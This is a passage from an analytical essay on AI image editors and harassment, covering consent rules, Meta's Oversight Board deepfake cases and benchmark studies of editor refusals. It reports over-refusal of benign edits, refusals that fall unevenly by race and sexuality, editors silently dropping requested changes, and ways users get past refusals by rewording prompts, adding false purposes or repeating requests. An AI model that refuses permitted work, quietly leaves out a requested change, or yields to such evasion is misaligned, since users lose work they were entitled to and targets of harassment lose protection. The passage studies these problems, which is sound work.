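| Adding a hijab | No | Only if the list names the hijab, even for a woman who wants to see herself in one |

The last two rows are the hardest because the harm has little to do with how much skin the picture shows. An edit that adds clothes can't break a rule against revealing ones. Tenbarge recalls the account DignifAI, which gained more than 50,000 followers in 2024 by using AI to cover women up and remove their tattoos. Mary Anne Franks told WIRED that edits like the ones to religious clothing were worse in some ways than openly sexual ones "because it's subtle".

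A company could put head coverings on the list and refuse to remove any of them from a real person. This would protect a woman in a hijab, but the company would also have to refuse a man who wants a bobble hat taken off his own passport photo. If it protected only religious clothing, it would have to work out what a garment means to the person wearing it. That is hard to do from a photo, because a scarf worn as a religious duty may look much the same as one worn against the wind or to hide hair loss from chemotherapy. The narrower consent rule, which would ask for agreement before any change to a person's dress, avoids that question, but the system would then have to find out whether the person asking is the person in the photo.

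The answer was easy to find for Al-Khatahtbeh, who had posted the photo herself and runs a website called MuslimGirl.com. It would have been much harder to find in a case that preceded the Guardian's October tests. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) describes how Julien Odoul, a far-right member of the French parliament, posted an altered photo of a real Muslim woman without her hijab and long-sleeved dress, captioned "LIBERTÉ FRANÇAISE". Nobody has established which software made it. The original showed her crossing a street, and somebody else had posted it. An image editor given that photo would have had no profile or posts of hers to consult, but her headscarf alone is probably enough to guess that she would mind the edit.

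## Meta's harassment rules: what judging by target and context caught and missed

Meta already bases some decisions on what the person in a picture would mind. When it decides whether to remove a post from Facebook, Instagram or Threads, it considers who is in the post and, in some cases, whether that person has complained. Meta wrote these rules for existing posts rather than requests to an image editor, but they are public and detailed, and the Oversight Board has examined how Meta applied them to several altered pictures. This makes them a fairly good test of context-based rules in practice.

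### Four tiers of protection

Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy protects public figures the least, because Meta wants people to be able to criticise those in the news. Public figures include state and national officials, candidates for those offices, people with more than a million followers, and people who receive substantial news coverage. The policy gives more protection to "limited scope" public figures, who are known mainly for activism or journalism or became famous against their will. It protects private adults more than either group, and it gives the most protection to children who aren't public figures.

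Meta groups the protections into four tiers, each of which adds to the ones before it:

1. Tier 1 protects everybody, for example from calls for them to kill themselves and from derogatory sexualised alterations of their picture.
2. Tier 2 protects everybody except adults who are fully public figures. Meta removes pictures that someone has manipulated to draw negative attention to a physical feature, such as a nose or an ear.
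3. Tier 3 protects private adults, private minors, and minors who became famous involuntarily. It covers insults to a person's character and "unwanted manipulated imagery", among other things.
4. Tier 4 protects only private minors, for example from allegations that they have committed a crime.

Private adults get the Tier 3 protections only through *self-reporting*, which means the target has to report a post personally before Meta considers removing it. Children also have to self-report for some of these protections, including the one against manipulated imagery. For certain kinds of content, Meta accepts confirmation from the target's authorised representative as well.

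The table applies the policy to five posts. Meta might still remove some of the posts marked "stays up" under its other rules, such as those on hate speech.

| Post | Prime minister | Adult known for her activism | Private adult | Private child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A degrading sexualised edit | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| A statement that the person is ugly | Removed only if the poster makes sure they see it, for example by tagging them | Removed | Removed | Removed |
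| A photo with the nose enlarged to mock it | Stays up | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Any other altered photo the person doesn't want | Stays up | Stays up | Removed if the target reports it | Removed if the target reports it |
| "She is tall" | Stays up | Stays up | Removed if the target reports it | Removed if the target reports it |

Even a description that is neither false nor rude, such as "she is tall" in the last row, can hurt. A girl whose classmates comment on her height every day may dread hearing it again. Meta can't know in advance which neutral descriptions hurt, so it lets the person described decide.

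The edit that makes someone look heavier falls between the third and fourth rows. If a moderator thinks the picture draws negative attention to the person's stomach, Meta can remove it without hearing from the person edited, but if it merely shows a heavier person, Meta has to wait for a report. Neither rule applies to a prime minister.

The third and fourth rows also produce an odd result for the target of a pile-on. An adult who becomes famous against her will is a limited scope public figure, so she keeps Tier 2 protections but not Tier 3 protections. A large enough pile-on could therefore remove her protection against unwanted manipulated imagery by making her well known.

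Meta also removes "directed mass harassment" of people at heightened risk of offline harm, anywhere on its services. These people include human rights defenders, minors, election officials, and ethnic and religious minorities in conflict zones. For anyone else, the rule applies only when the harassment reaches a personal space, such as their inbox or profile. The content must also either break the rules that protect private individuals, or be objectionable and based on a protected characteristic, such as religion. Meta can disable accounts that take part in mass harassment as members of a state-run or "adversarial" network.

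This is the only part of the policy that addresses the total effect of many posts. It fits organised campaigns better than the loosely connected crowds Marwick described. It does little for an ordinary person whom thousands of people mock on their own pages without writing to her.

### The video of the campaigner

The case that tested these rules most directly began with a television-style news interview. A young Muslim woman in Europe, volunteering for a women's health campaign group, talked about reducing the stigma around health conditions in ethnic minority communities. People around the world then mocked her appearance. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) describes one of the resulting Facebook posts, which Meta had left up.

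Somebody had used AI to alter the interview. In the new version, the woman says she holds an official health position and will demonstrate how to stay in shape. She then exercises, and gives advice about eating while she eats junk food. The real interview had nothing to do with diet or exercise. The post received more than 5,000 views and more than 50 comments, several of which ridiculed her weight and her hijab.

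A user reported the post as bullying. Meta's systems didn't prioritise the report for human review, so the post stayed up. Meta didn't prioritise the user's appeal either. The user then appealed to the Board, arguing that the video used the woman's likeness without her consent and shamed her for her health advocacy. When the Board raised the case with Meta, the company concluded that the post was within its rules.

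Meta's first reason was that the post contained no "statements of inferiority about physical appearance". It accepted that combining health advice with junk food could be an implicit comment on the woman's looks, but it found no explicit attack. Requiring an explicit attack has some merit, because moderators who search for implied insults will find some that nobody intended. But this joke only works if viewers supply the insult themselves, and the commenters had written it directly under the video.

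Meta also noted that the woman hadn't reported the post herself, so it couldn't consider removing the video as unwanted manipulated imagery.

As Meta read the rule, a report from her wouldn't have helped anyway. The company told the Board that the rule covered manipulations that "alter a person's look", such as the face or body, but not false pictures of what a person is doing. It would cover an edit that made the woman heavier but not one that put a burger in her hand. Tears are harder to classify, because they change her face but also suggest that she cried. The former partner's photo with the green door would fall outside the rule, since only the background is false.

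A target has little apparent reason to care about this distinction. The rule protects only private individuals and some children, so a ban on false conduct would still let a cartoonist show a prime minister eating something they never ate. This weakens the argument Meta could make that such a ban would catch a great deal of satire, which usually shows people doing things they never did.

### What the Board decided

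On 17 September 2026 the Board overturned Meta's decision. *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the Board found the video broke Meta's bullying and harassment policy. The Board said the video was part of a broader series of AI-made pictures and videos mocking the woman, some of which had received tens of millions of views. It also described a wider pattern in which women who speak out publicly are targeted with such material.

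The Board asked Meta to broaden its definition of unwanted manipulated imagery to more clearly cover deepfakes that show private individuals saying or doing things they didn't. Since the Board wanted to change that rule, it presumably found the breach in a different part of the policy.

In a second ruling that day, the Board ordered Meta to remove a fake video of a Scottish councillor. Kitson counts twelve recommendations across the two cases, while Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, counts nine. The recommendations include tougher penalties for accounts that repeatedly spread misleading AI content, a warning screen in front of some of it, and lower placement in feeds for anything labelled "high risk". Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally*, noted that the Board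 also wants Meta to prioritise user reports of AI content.

Meta has to obey the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but it doesn't have to adopt the Board's recommendations, only respond to them within 60 days. The recommendations still have some influence. The Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024) reports that Meta has implemented or started on 60% of the Board's more than 250 recommendations.

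The ruling did little to reduce the mockery the woman faced. It came three months after the Board took the case, and the post had about 5,000 views, at most 0.05% of the wider series' total. In *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), Meta committed to removing the post within seven days and, where technically possible, acting on content that was "identical and in the same context", but the other videos in the series weren't identical.

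The second half of that condition follows from judging by context. Meta's policy lets people share bullying content in order to condemn it, so a journalist might legitimately post the same video in an article about abuse, and even an exact copy may need a fresh judgement. By contrast, Meta could remove copies of an explicit AI image of an American public figure automatically. The Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* explains that Meta had added the image to a bank of pictures that human reviewers had found to break its rules, and its systems removed a later copy as soon as they matched it.

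### Why Meta waits for the target

Meta says it requires self-reporting in certain cases because this "helps us understand that the person targeted feels bullied or harassed". That is a good reason, since a stranger could easily mistake the picture of the brother in a clown costume for mockery and report it, even though the brother liked it. If anyone's report were enough, people could also use the rule to remove jokes they found distasteful or posts by people they disliked.

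With self-reporting, as with OpenAI's opt-out list, people count as agreeing until they object. A complaint from the target is better evidence of their wishes than any guess from a photo. The protection against comments like "she is tall" would be unworkable without self-reporting.

Under a self-reporting rule, the target has to find the post before she can report it. The campaigner would have had to search for videos of herself among material with tens of millions of views, watch enough of each one to recognise it, and report each separately. Someone who has sensibly filtered out the abuse won't see much of it, and can't report what she doesn't see. If X hid the Grok images from Amani Al-Khatahtbeh alone, as she alleges, a self-reporting rule there would have left them up, because the only person able to get them removed couldn't see them.

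The Oversight Board had considered this problem in June 2026, in a case about an eight-second Instagram video. The video, reportedly made with AI, showed a woman who was not a public figure adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's automated system flagged it the next day as potentially harmful and likely to spread, but the Board found that Meta had not prioritised it for human review. Two users, one of them a friend of the woman, reported it a few days later, but it still stayed up. Meta's experts later decided to leave it available to adults.

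The Oversight Board ordered the content's removal. Experts it consulted thought that victims benefit most from rapid removal and from ways of flagging content that don't require them to report it themselves. The Board's *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes* recommended letting users name "connected accounts", such as trusted friends or relatives, that could report posts for them. The Board also wanted Meta to treat AI-made sexual impersonation in a video as a sign that the person impersonated hadn't consented.

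Connected accounts keep much of what is good about self-reporting. A friend is more likely than a stranger to know whether the brother minds the clown costume, and political opponents can't appoint themselves. The friend can also do the searching so the target doesn't have to. But naming a friend, like registering a likeness, helps most when people do it before an attack.

A report from the person targeted doesn't guarantee human review either. The Scottish councillor reported the fake video of herself, in which she appeared to welcome refugees even if they committed rape. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, no human at Meta reviewed her report or her appeal. Another user took the case to the Board.

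The rule on unwanted manipulated imagery wouldn't have protected the councillor even if someone had read her report. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* explains that the company doesn't extend that protection to adult public figures. The Board agreed that she was one and that the bullying policy therefore didn't require removal. This is a harsh result for a local politician, because Meta's definition of a public figure names state and national officials, not councillors, and the Board acknowledged that local politicians often lack the resources to respond to deepfakes.

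The video eventually came down because a majority of the Board found that it implicitly accused refugees as a group of predatory sexual crime, which broke Meta's rules on hateful conduct. A minority thought the video was really about the councillor's supposed views. If the fake had shown her saying something equally damaging about her own family, it could not have been removed under those rules.

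### A bloodied face and a film poster

In May 2025 the Board ruled on another picture of a woman, a Facebook post showing the face of a prominent Peruvian human rights defender, altered, probably with AI, so that blood ran down it. Meta had left the post up. A majority of the Board considered it a veiled threat and ordered its removal under Meta's rules on violence, not its rules on bullying.

Context mattered a good deal in that case because a horror film might use an almost identical image of an actor on its poster. The man who posted the picture belonged to La Resistencia, a group known for targeting journalists and human rights defenders in Peru. The Board also asked Meta to make clear that its ban on "coded statements" threatening violence applied to pictures as well as words. Meta had the same trouble a year later in the campaigner's case, when it looked for a "statement" about her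 appearance in a video that made its point without one.

Meta made the opposite mistake with an edited film poster. In August 2024, a Facebook user posted the poster for the comedy *Dumb and Dumber* with the actors' faces replaced by those of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidates for US president and vice-president. As in the original, the two figures were grabbing each other's nipples through their clothes. Meta removed the post under its ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop" and restored it after the user appealed to the Board.

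The Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) contrasts this post with two explicit AI images of female public figures that did break the same rule. According to the Board's *New Decision Addresses Meta’s Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images*, Meta had told the Board that the term meant images sexualised in ways "likely to be unwanted by the target and thus perceived as derogatory". The Board thought "non-consensual" would be clearer than "derogatory".

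Neither definition easily allows the poster, since the two candidates presumably didn't want it and certainly hadn't agreed to it. It is acceptable because they were asking for people's votes, the film is a famous comedy, and nobody could mistake the picture for sexual content about them. A consent rule without an exception for political satire would have required removing the poster.

Meta's policy is context-based, but more attention to context would have prevented the mistaken removal of a joke about politicians. The ban on derogatory sexualised images is in Tier 1 and applies equally to everyone, so it is the part of the policy closest to a content-based rule. Whoever or whatever removed the post probably saw two real people's faces on bodies that were touching each other's chests, and considered nothing else.

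### What went wrong in each case

The Oversight Board's *Image of gender based violence* (2024) concerns a Facebook post that mocked a woman who had been attacked. A user reported the post, but Meta's system automatically closed the report after 48 hours without anyone reviewing it, and the post stayed up for nearly two years. After the Board asked about it, Meta agreed that the post had broken its bullying rules all along.

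| Picture or video | What Meta did | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Photo mocking a victim of violence | Left it up for nearly two years | Closed the report unread |
| *Dumb and Dumber* poster with two candidates' faces | Removed it, then restored it | Took satire for sexual humiliation |
| Peruvian human rights defender with blood on her face | Left it up | Didn't recognise a threat made through a picture |
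| Sexualised video of a woman who was not a public figure | Left it up, later for adults only | Didn't prioritise its own system's alert or two reports |
| Fake video of a Scottish councillor | Left it up | Left the target's own report unread |
| Fake video of a health campaigner | Left it up | Left the report unread, then applied its rules too literally |

These cases can't show how often Meta makes mistakes, because the Board chooses difficult ones and people rarely appeal against decisions they agree with. But they show that several things can go wrong before anyone applies a context-based rule. In four of the six, nobody at Meta read the users' reports until much later, if ever. Unread reports would be a problem under any rule that depends on them, but they do more damage to a context-based one, because a classifier can often recognise nudity without help, while somebody has to notice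 that a woman eating a burger is the woman from last week's interview.

Better automation may reduce the number of unread reports. Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use advanced AI models for moderation. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) welcomes the prospect of finding violations on a scale that human reviewers and older classifiers can't match, but warns that language models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. The campaigner's video depends on those things, so a model might read every report about it and still reach the same conclusion as Meta's staff.

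The sexualised video also suggests that a company with context-based rules can still decide cases by what the picture shows. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* argues that Meta missed the harm because its definition of intimate imagery relies on visible nudity and sexual encounters. The chatbots in the Guardian's test seemed to rely on visible skin in a similar way.

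### What carries over to an image editor

An image editor that checks every request has to reach a decision before it returns a picture, so unread reports don't pile up. A company could therefore largely avoid the Board's most common complaint about Meta by checking requests at this stage. The target is still no better placed to object, because she doesn't know about the request. If the editor allows it, she has no post to report until somebody publishes the result.

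For the same reason, self-reporting can't work in its original form. Meta can leave "unwanted manipulated imagery" up until the target complains, but an image editor has to choose a default for edits of people who have said nothing, just as it would with a register of likenesses.

A complaint about one picture could still help block later requests. Suppose the woman in the thousand-edit example reports the first burger picture she receives and gives the company the original photo. The editor could then refuse to alter that photo for anyone else. It would only need to recognise a known image, as Meta's bank already does, not her face. This would not stop the first few edits but might prevent hundreds more. The crowd could still switch to another photo, and the company would have to check that the complaint came from her.

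An editing tool has better evidence than Meta did in one respect, because it receives the user's instruction. Meta had to infer the meaning from the finished video. An instruction to show a health campaigner eating junk food while she gives fitness advice describes the joke fairly plainly. The video's maker could have hidden the joke by asking for the gym scenes and the food separately and joining them afterwards, but many people wouldn't bother unless the tool had refused them once.

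An image editor should probably not copy Meta's line between how people look and what they do. It would let through most edits that joke about what someone appears to be doing, and the Board has now told Meta to move it. The line might still appeal to engineers, because changes to a face or body are easier to list than the many humiliating things a person could appear to be doing.

Meta's distinction between public figures and private individuals is more useful, provided that news coverage doesn't reduce someone's protection. The target of a pile-on often gets a lot of unwanted coverage. Public office, the test suggested for the narrower consent rule, would be a safer basis for reducing protection because people choose to seek it. The Scottish councillor would lose some protection under that test too, unless the company limited it to national office.

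The film poster would then be easy to allow, because both people in it were running for the country's two highest offices. The same poster with two classmates' faces would be sexual bullying. An editor that saw only two young-looking strangers and a famous comedy would have to work out whether it was being asked to make the political poster or the bullying one.

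## How well image editors can tell a harassing request from an ordinary one

An image editor has to combine what the photo shows with what the user typed to tell the political poster from the bullying one. Applying a context-based rule also requires facts about accounts, threads and crowds, but those facts probably won't help much if the system can't combine the photo with the text.

### Nine instructions for every photo

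Yang and colleagues tested this with 660 images, half of them safe and half unsafe, spread evenly over eleven kinds of risk, including violence, sexual content and harassment. They paired every image with the same nine instructions. Three were neutral (such as adjusting the brightness), three would reduce a risk (such as blurring private details), and three asked for something harmful (such as adding unsafe elements). Because the wording never changed, any difference in how a system treated safe and unsafe images had to come from the images.

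The researchers measured wrong refusals by counting how often each system blocked a benign edit, meaning either a neutral edit of a safe image or a risk-reducing edit of any image.

| System | Benign edits blocked | Harmful instructions blocked | Neutral edits of unsafe images blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 14.0% | 87.1% | 24.2% |
| OpenAI's editor | 11.5% | 81.6% | 22.4% |
| Alibaba's Qwen, online service | 4.7% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
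| Qwen, on the researchers' hardware | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen's online service never refused outright. It kept returning an error message for some requests, and the researchers counted those as blocks.

When an instruction was harmful, it made almost no difference whether the image was safe. Gemini allowed 13.1% of those requests on safe images and 12.7% on unsafe ones. OpenAI's editor may have been reacting to particular words. It blocked one harmful instruction every time but allowed another in a third of attempts, although OpenAI's moderation tool scored both as equally risky.

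Sexual images were the exception: OpenAI's editor allowed 60.4% of requests on the safe images in that category and only 14.8% on the unsafe ones. In the hateful category, it allowed 65.9% on safe images and 68.1% on unsafe ones. Companies have had many years to build nudity detectors, and the results suggest that these systems can apply a rule about nudity better than any other.

The rate of wrong refusals also depended on the photos. On 200 everyday photos unrelated to any risk, Gemini blocked 3.6% of benign edits and OpenAI's editor blocked 0.7%. On safe images that touched on a risky subject, such as a harmless picture from the violence category, the rates were about 11% and 7%. The overall rates in the table are higher because both systems also blocked about a fifth of requests to blur or soften an unsafe image. Someone who wanted to hide the worst part of a humiliating picture of herself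 before showing it to the police could easily be refused.

Harassment was one of the eleven categories, but the instructions had to suit any image, so none of them was "make this person heavier". The 87.1% therefore measures how well Gemini caught openly harmful requests, and a pupil can mock a classmate without making one.

### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

More research covers wrong refusals by systems that generate images from text alone. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collects 4,600 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks in the game Minecraft. On a sample of these, refusal rates ranged from 2.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 to 51.7% for DALL·E 3 inside ChatGPT. DALL·E 3 refused only 18.5% through OpenAI's developer interface, so many of the refusals in ChatGPT probably came from the checks around the model.

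These rates overstate how often ordinary users met a refusal, because the researchers kept prompts that another model tended to refuse. But systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean the two always rose together.

A system can also refuse harmless requests while allowing harmful ones. In the category of illegal activities, ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of their harmful counterparts. It refused a prompt for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes, but allowed the harmful version, which showed people doing the same thing in a warehouse and didn't mention a game.

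### Refusals that depend on who is in the picture

A system that tries to protect vulnerable people may refuse them more often. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) took 1,002 AI-generated faces and asked for edits that made each person look Hispanic, Asian, Black or White, and gay or straight. They used the same Google and OpenAI models as Yang's team and tried each request five times. OpenAI's model still refused 17% to 30% of the requests after five tries, depending on the collection the faces came from, while Google's refused almost none.

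OpenAI's model refused requests to make people look gay more often than requests to make them look straight, and refused requests for Asian and Hispanic more often than for Black or White. The first difference may be defensible, because people use "gay" as an insult, so requests to make a stranger look gay may be malicious more often. But refusing them more often also implies that looking gay is more shameful than looking straight, which is close to Joanne Jang's complaint about refusing to make people heavier. The experiment can't settle which concern matters more, because nobody knows how many people making such requests mean to mock someone.

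Other tests found similar gaps:

- Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of their requests, mostly ones connected with race, religion or profession. For OpenAI's GPT Image 2 the figure was 0.3%.
- According to *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026), DALL·E 3 refused 72% of political prompts written in Chinese about China, but under 17% of those for English-speaking countries.
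- In *VISTA* (2026), a Qwen model refused to describe 50.8% of the Asian people it was shown and 35.4% of the Black people. However, four of the six models in that test hardly ever refused anyone.

Editors can still treat people unequally after accepting a request. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave three freely available editors 84 portraits and 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a doctor or a wheelchair user. None of the instructions mentioned skin colour. The editors lightened the skin in 72–75% of the edits of Indian and Black people, compared with 44% for White people. AI models did most of the scoring, but human raters found a difference in the same direction.

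Results are better for simple changes. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, examined about a million edits to celebrities' hair, hats, glasses and poses. Only two of the six editors were consistently biased by gender or skin tone in how well they followed the instruction or kept the face recognisable. But the editors made more unrequested changes to men, especially dark-skinned men, and to older people.

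None of these tests compared refusals for a woman in a headscarf with refusals for the same woman without one. A company that told its image editor to be careful with headscarves would need that comparison, because Muslim women editing their own photos would be the people most often wrongly refused.

### Meaning that needs both the picture and the words

The same caption can be kind or cruel depending on the picture, as when "Well done" appears under a graduation photo or a photo of someone who has just fallen over. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) tests whether models can judge words and pictures together. For many hateful memes, it includes a version with a different picture or caption that makes the meme harmless, so a system that used only the words or only the picture would do badly. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020) reports that the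 best models of the time reached 64.73% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for people.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, gave the same memes to GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and it scored 75.8%. They also built a harder test from pictures and captions. In most of the hard cases, a harmless picture and a harmless caption became hateful together. In the rest, both looked hateful but the combination wasn't. GPT-5 was right in 93.6% of the easy cases but only 24.8% of the hard ones.

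When other models argued for and against each case before GPT-5 decided, its accuracy on the hard cases rose to 69.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 78.1% without any debate, and newer models may well do better. But Gemini was right in only 61.3% of cases where one half looked hateful and the other half made it harmless, so a system like that would detect more hidden insults but also wrongly flag more harmless requests.

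High scores on tests of this kind can mislead. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined five public safety tests that combine pictures with requests, and found that a detector could do well on every one without combining the two. They then built a test that ruled this out. Each group of four cases paired each of two scenes, one safe and one hazardous, with each of two requests, one to describe and one to act. Only acting in the hazardous scene was dangerous. A detector using just the picture or just the words could pick out the dangerous case in at most half the groups.

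Simple detectors attached to the internal states of two models picked out the harassing request in 96% and 93% of groups, so those states contained the information needed for a joint judgement. But detectors trained on one public test did little better than guessing on another, which is a bad sign for a company whose users keep finding new ways to harass people.

An image editor also has to judge a picture's purpose. In *Seeing the Edit* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers sorted 200 edits by their most plausible purpose, such as making a photo prettier, spreading misinformation or making a joke. Two reviewers chose the same purpose 79% of the time, and in 12.3% of their answers reviewers said they couldn't tell. A model trained on such labels and shown only the edited picture was right 64.2% of the time, compared with 58.6% for always guessing the most common purpose. The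 model did no better than that guess on kinds of edit that were not in its training data, which included changes of facial expression.

An image editor also has the original photo and the instruction, but the instruction may not help, because a harassing request can be worded politely, as in "Please add a few tears to her face." Nguyen and colleagues hid the instructions from the AI models that supplied the training labels because the polite wording had made every edit seem more innocent.

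### No direct test yet

None of these tests directly measures harassment that looks harmless. The purposes in *Seeing the Edit* include humour but not humiliation, and the hateful pairs attack groups more than particular people. *VETO* (2026) comes closest, as it includes edits that would damage the reputation of invented people through misleading context, without explicit violence. But it tests ways of protecting photos against editing and doesn't record whether an image editor refuses.

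Researchers could test this directly by taking two versions of a consenting volunteer's photo, one plain and one in a screenshot surrounded by mocking replies, and pairing each with two requests, "brighten this" and "make her heavier". A system would pass only if it refused to make her heavier in the screenshot and allowed the other three edits. This would test only context visible in the picture, so researchers would need other cases for harassment that is apparent only from an account's history or from requests by many people.

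### Why the rate of harassment matters

If harassment is rare, even a detector that catches 90% of harassing requests and wrongly refuses 5% of others would refuse many innocent people. These rates are illustrative but close to Gemini's on everyday photos, where it blocked 88.8% of harmful instructions and 3.6% of benign ones. They are probably too optimistic for harassment, since harassers seldom state their intent.

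The table applies the detector to 100,000 requests in two places. In the first, 1 request in 1,000 is harassing, and in the second, perhaps under a stranger's viral post, 1 in 10 is. Both shares are also illustrative.

| | 1 in 1,000 is harassing | 1 in 10 is harassing |
|---|---|---|
| Harassing requests stopped | 90 | 9,000 |
| Harassing requests missed | 10 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary requests refused | 4,995 | 4,500 |
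| Ordinary refusals per harassing request stopped | About 55 | 0.5 |

The detector is the same in both columns. If *p* is the share of requests that are harassing, *c* the share of harassing requests the detector catches, and *f* the share of ordinary requests it refuses, the number in the last row is *f*(1 − *p*) / (*c* × *p*).

The detector flags harassing requests 18 times as often as ordinary ones (90% against 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds of harassment by 18. In the quiet place, the odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to about 1 to 55. Under the viral post, they start at 1 to 9 and rise to 2 to 1. The starting odds are 111 times as high under the viral post as in the quiet place, so where a request comes from changes the odds by a factor about six times as large as the flag does.

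Knowing where a request is made can therefore matter more than having a better detector. If engineers halved the rate of wrong refusals, the quiet place would still have about 28 wrong refusals for every harassing request stopped. To match the ratio under the viral post, the detector would have to wrongly refuse only about 1 in 2,200 ordinary requests, less than a hundredth of the original rate.

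Measured rates of harassing requests are hard to find. Fontana and colleagues found requests for sexualised edits in about 3% of the Grok conversations they analysed. If harassing requests of every kind were that common, the detector would refuse nearly two ordinary requests for each harassing one it stopped. Harassing requests are presumably much rarer in a private app that people use mostly for holiday photos.

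Location alone isn't enough, because the system still has to tell a jeering crowd from a footballer's fans. The 4,500 people wrongly refused under the viral post might include the woman's friends making a supportive picture, or a journalist blurring her face.

The ratio also doesn't show which errors are worse. Fifty-five people who can't make a friend look heavier for a birthday card each lose very little, while one picture might badly harm a target. But stopping one picture helps less when the target will receive 900 others.

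### Predictable mistakes and variable ones

A system that accurately applies a content-based rule makes the same mistakes every time. Under a ban on editing realistic photos of children, the sixteen-year-old who takes the medicine is refused each time she asks, and she knows which rule to object to. But a bully can also read the rule and plan around it.

Under a context-based rule, two people can send the same photo and instruction and get different answers for reasons neither can see. The rule is meant to work this way, but this makes mistakes hard to appeal. A user who is told that she seemed to be mocking someone would need to know what gave that impression, and the company might not want to tell her because bullies would learn from the explanation too.

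Repeating a request can sometimes get past a refusal. In Datta's experiment, OpenAI's model sometimes refused a request and then accepted an identical one. If a system refuses harassing requests 90% of the time and decides independently on each attempt, a bully who sends the same request five times has a 41% chance of getting the picture (1 − 0.9⁵). Real systems' decisions are probably less independent than this, and a company could remove the problem by recording each refusal and applying it to repeated requests.

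However, a published policy doesn't guarantee consistent decisions. All the companies in Yang's test had one, yet OpenAI's editor allowed 70.4% of requests involving unsafe political images and Gemini allowed 34.8%. Changing a rule can also take more than rewording it. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) labelled the same pictures under five written policies, and the share that counted as unsafe ranged from 0% to 59%. Detectors trained on one policy did much worse when given another, so a company that adds headscarves to its list may have to retrain its detector before the addition has much effect.

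### When people lie about their purpose

Cheng and colleagues also tried to get harmless prompts accepted by having a language model reword them, sometimes adding an innocent context such as education. ChatGPT's refusal rate in the illegal activities category fell from 74% to 3%. Some of that drop came from changing the request, since human raters thought only 44% of the new prompts kept their original meaning. But the result suggests that wording can greatly affect the decision, and someone lying about their purpose can use the same wording as an honest user.

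Whether a company should accept a stated purpose depends partly on how quickly false explanations spread among harassers. Suppose an explanation such as "for a film" gets through nine in ten of the people the illustrative detector wrongly refuses, along with half of the harassers it catches. Where harassing requests are rare, wrong refusals would fall from 4,995 to about 500, while missed harassing requests would rise from 10 to 55. Some companies might reasonably accept that trade-off.

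The detector would work much worse in the case of the viral post, where the first person to succeed can tell everyone else what to type. If 95% of the harassers it would have caught copy that person's excuse, it stops only 450 of the 10,000 harassing requests. A company could therefore consider users' explanations in ordinary use but ignore them when many people are targeting the same person.

### Alternatives to a flat refusal

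The system could respond to a suspicious request with a question, such as "Is this a photo of you?" or "Where will you use this?" In the quiet place, it would question about 55 ordinary users for each harasser. If each took ten seconds to answer, they would spend about nine minutes in total, which is a much smaller burden than 55 refusals. Some harassers would lie, so a question would stop fewer of them than a refusal would. But because questioning an ordinary user does so little harm, the company could ask in cases where it would hesitate to refuse.

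Another option is to change the picture until it is acceptable. *SafeEditor* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this in up to three rounds. The system wrongly rejected 0.13% of the harmless prompts from *OVERT*, while four ordinary filters wrongly rejected between 0.8% and 31.4%. This approach suits a picture with too much blood in it but works badly for the weight edit, because the bully would still find a slightly less heavy classmate funny, and the make-up artist would get a misleading reference for her padding.

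An editor that leaves out a requested change without saying so is worse for the user than one that refuses, because the user can at least see a refusal and go elsewhere. Seo and colleagues call it "soft erasure" when an editor returns a picture without most or all of the requested change. In one of their examples, an editor was asked to show someone in a wheelchair and returned a picture with no wheelchair.

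The system could offer the make-up artist the same heavier body with an invented face. She could still plan the padding, though not the actor's jowls, and the pupil wouldn't get a picture of his classmate. An invented face wouldn't work for the patient, who wants to see their own.

A visible mark saying AI altered the photo would make it harder to pass off added tears as real, unless someone cropped it out. Like an invisible watermark, it does little for the woman with the burger. It would also annoy someone who only wanted a passer-by removed from a wedding photo, so a company might use it only for changes to a person's face, body or actions.

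When an image editor refuses a request, it can give a reason. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Zero-Tolerance Policy on Photos Causes Silent Failure and Customer Churn*, a paying user complained that Gemini had blocked harmless changes to a personal photo without explanation. The user wrote that the most urgent fix was "not necessarily softening the policies" but saying why a request had failed. The user later reported that the problem had cleared up within 48 hours and attributed this to an update. The block may have been a fault rather than a refusal, but without a message, the user had spent hours trying to work out which rule the photo had broken.

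## Whether the model, the platform or the law should decide

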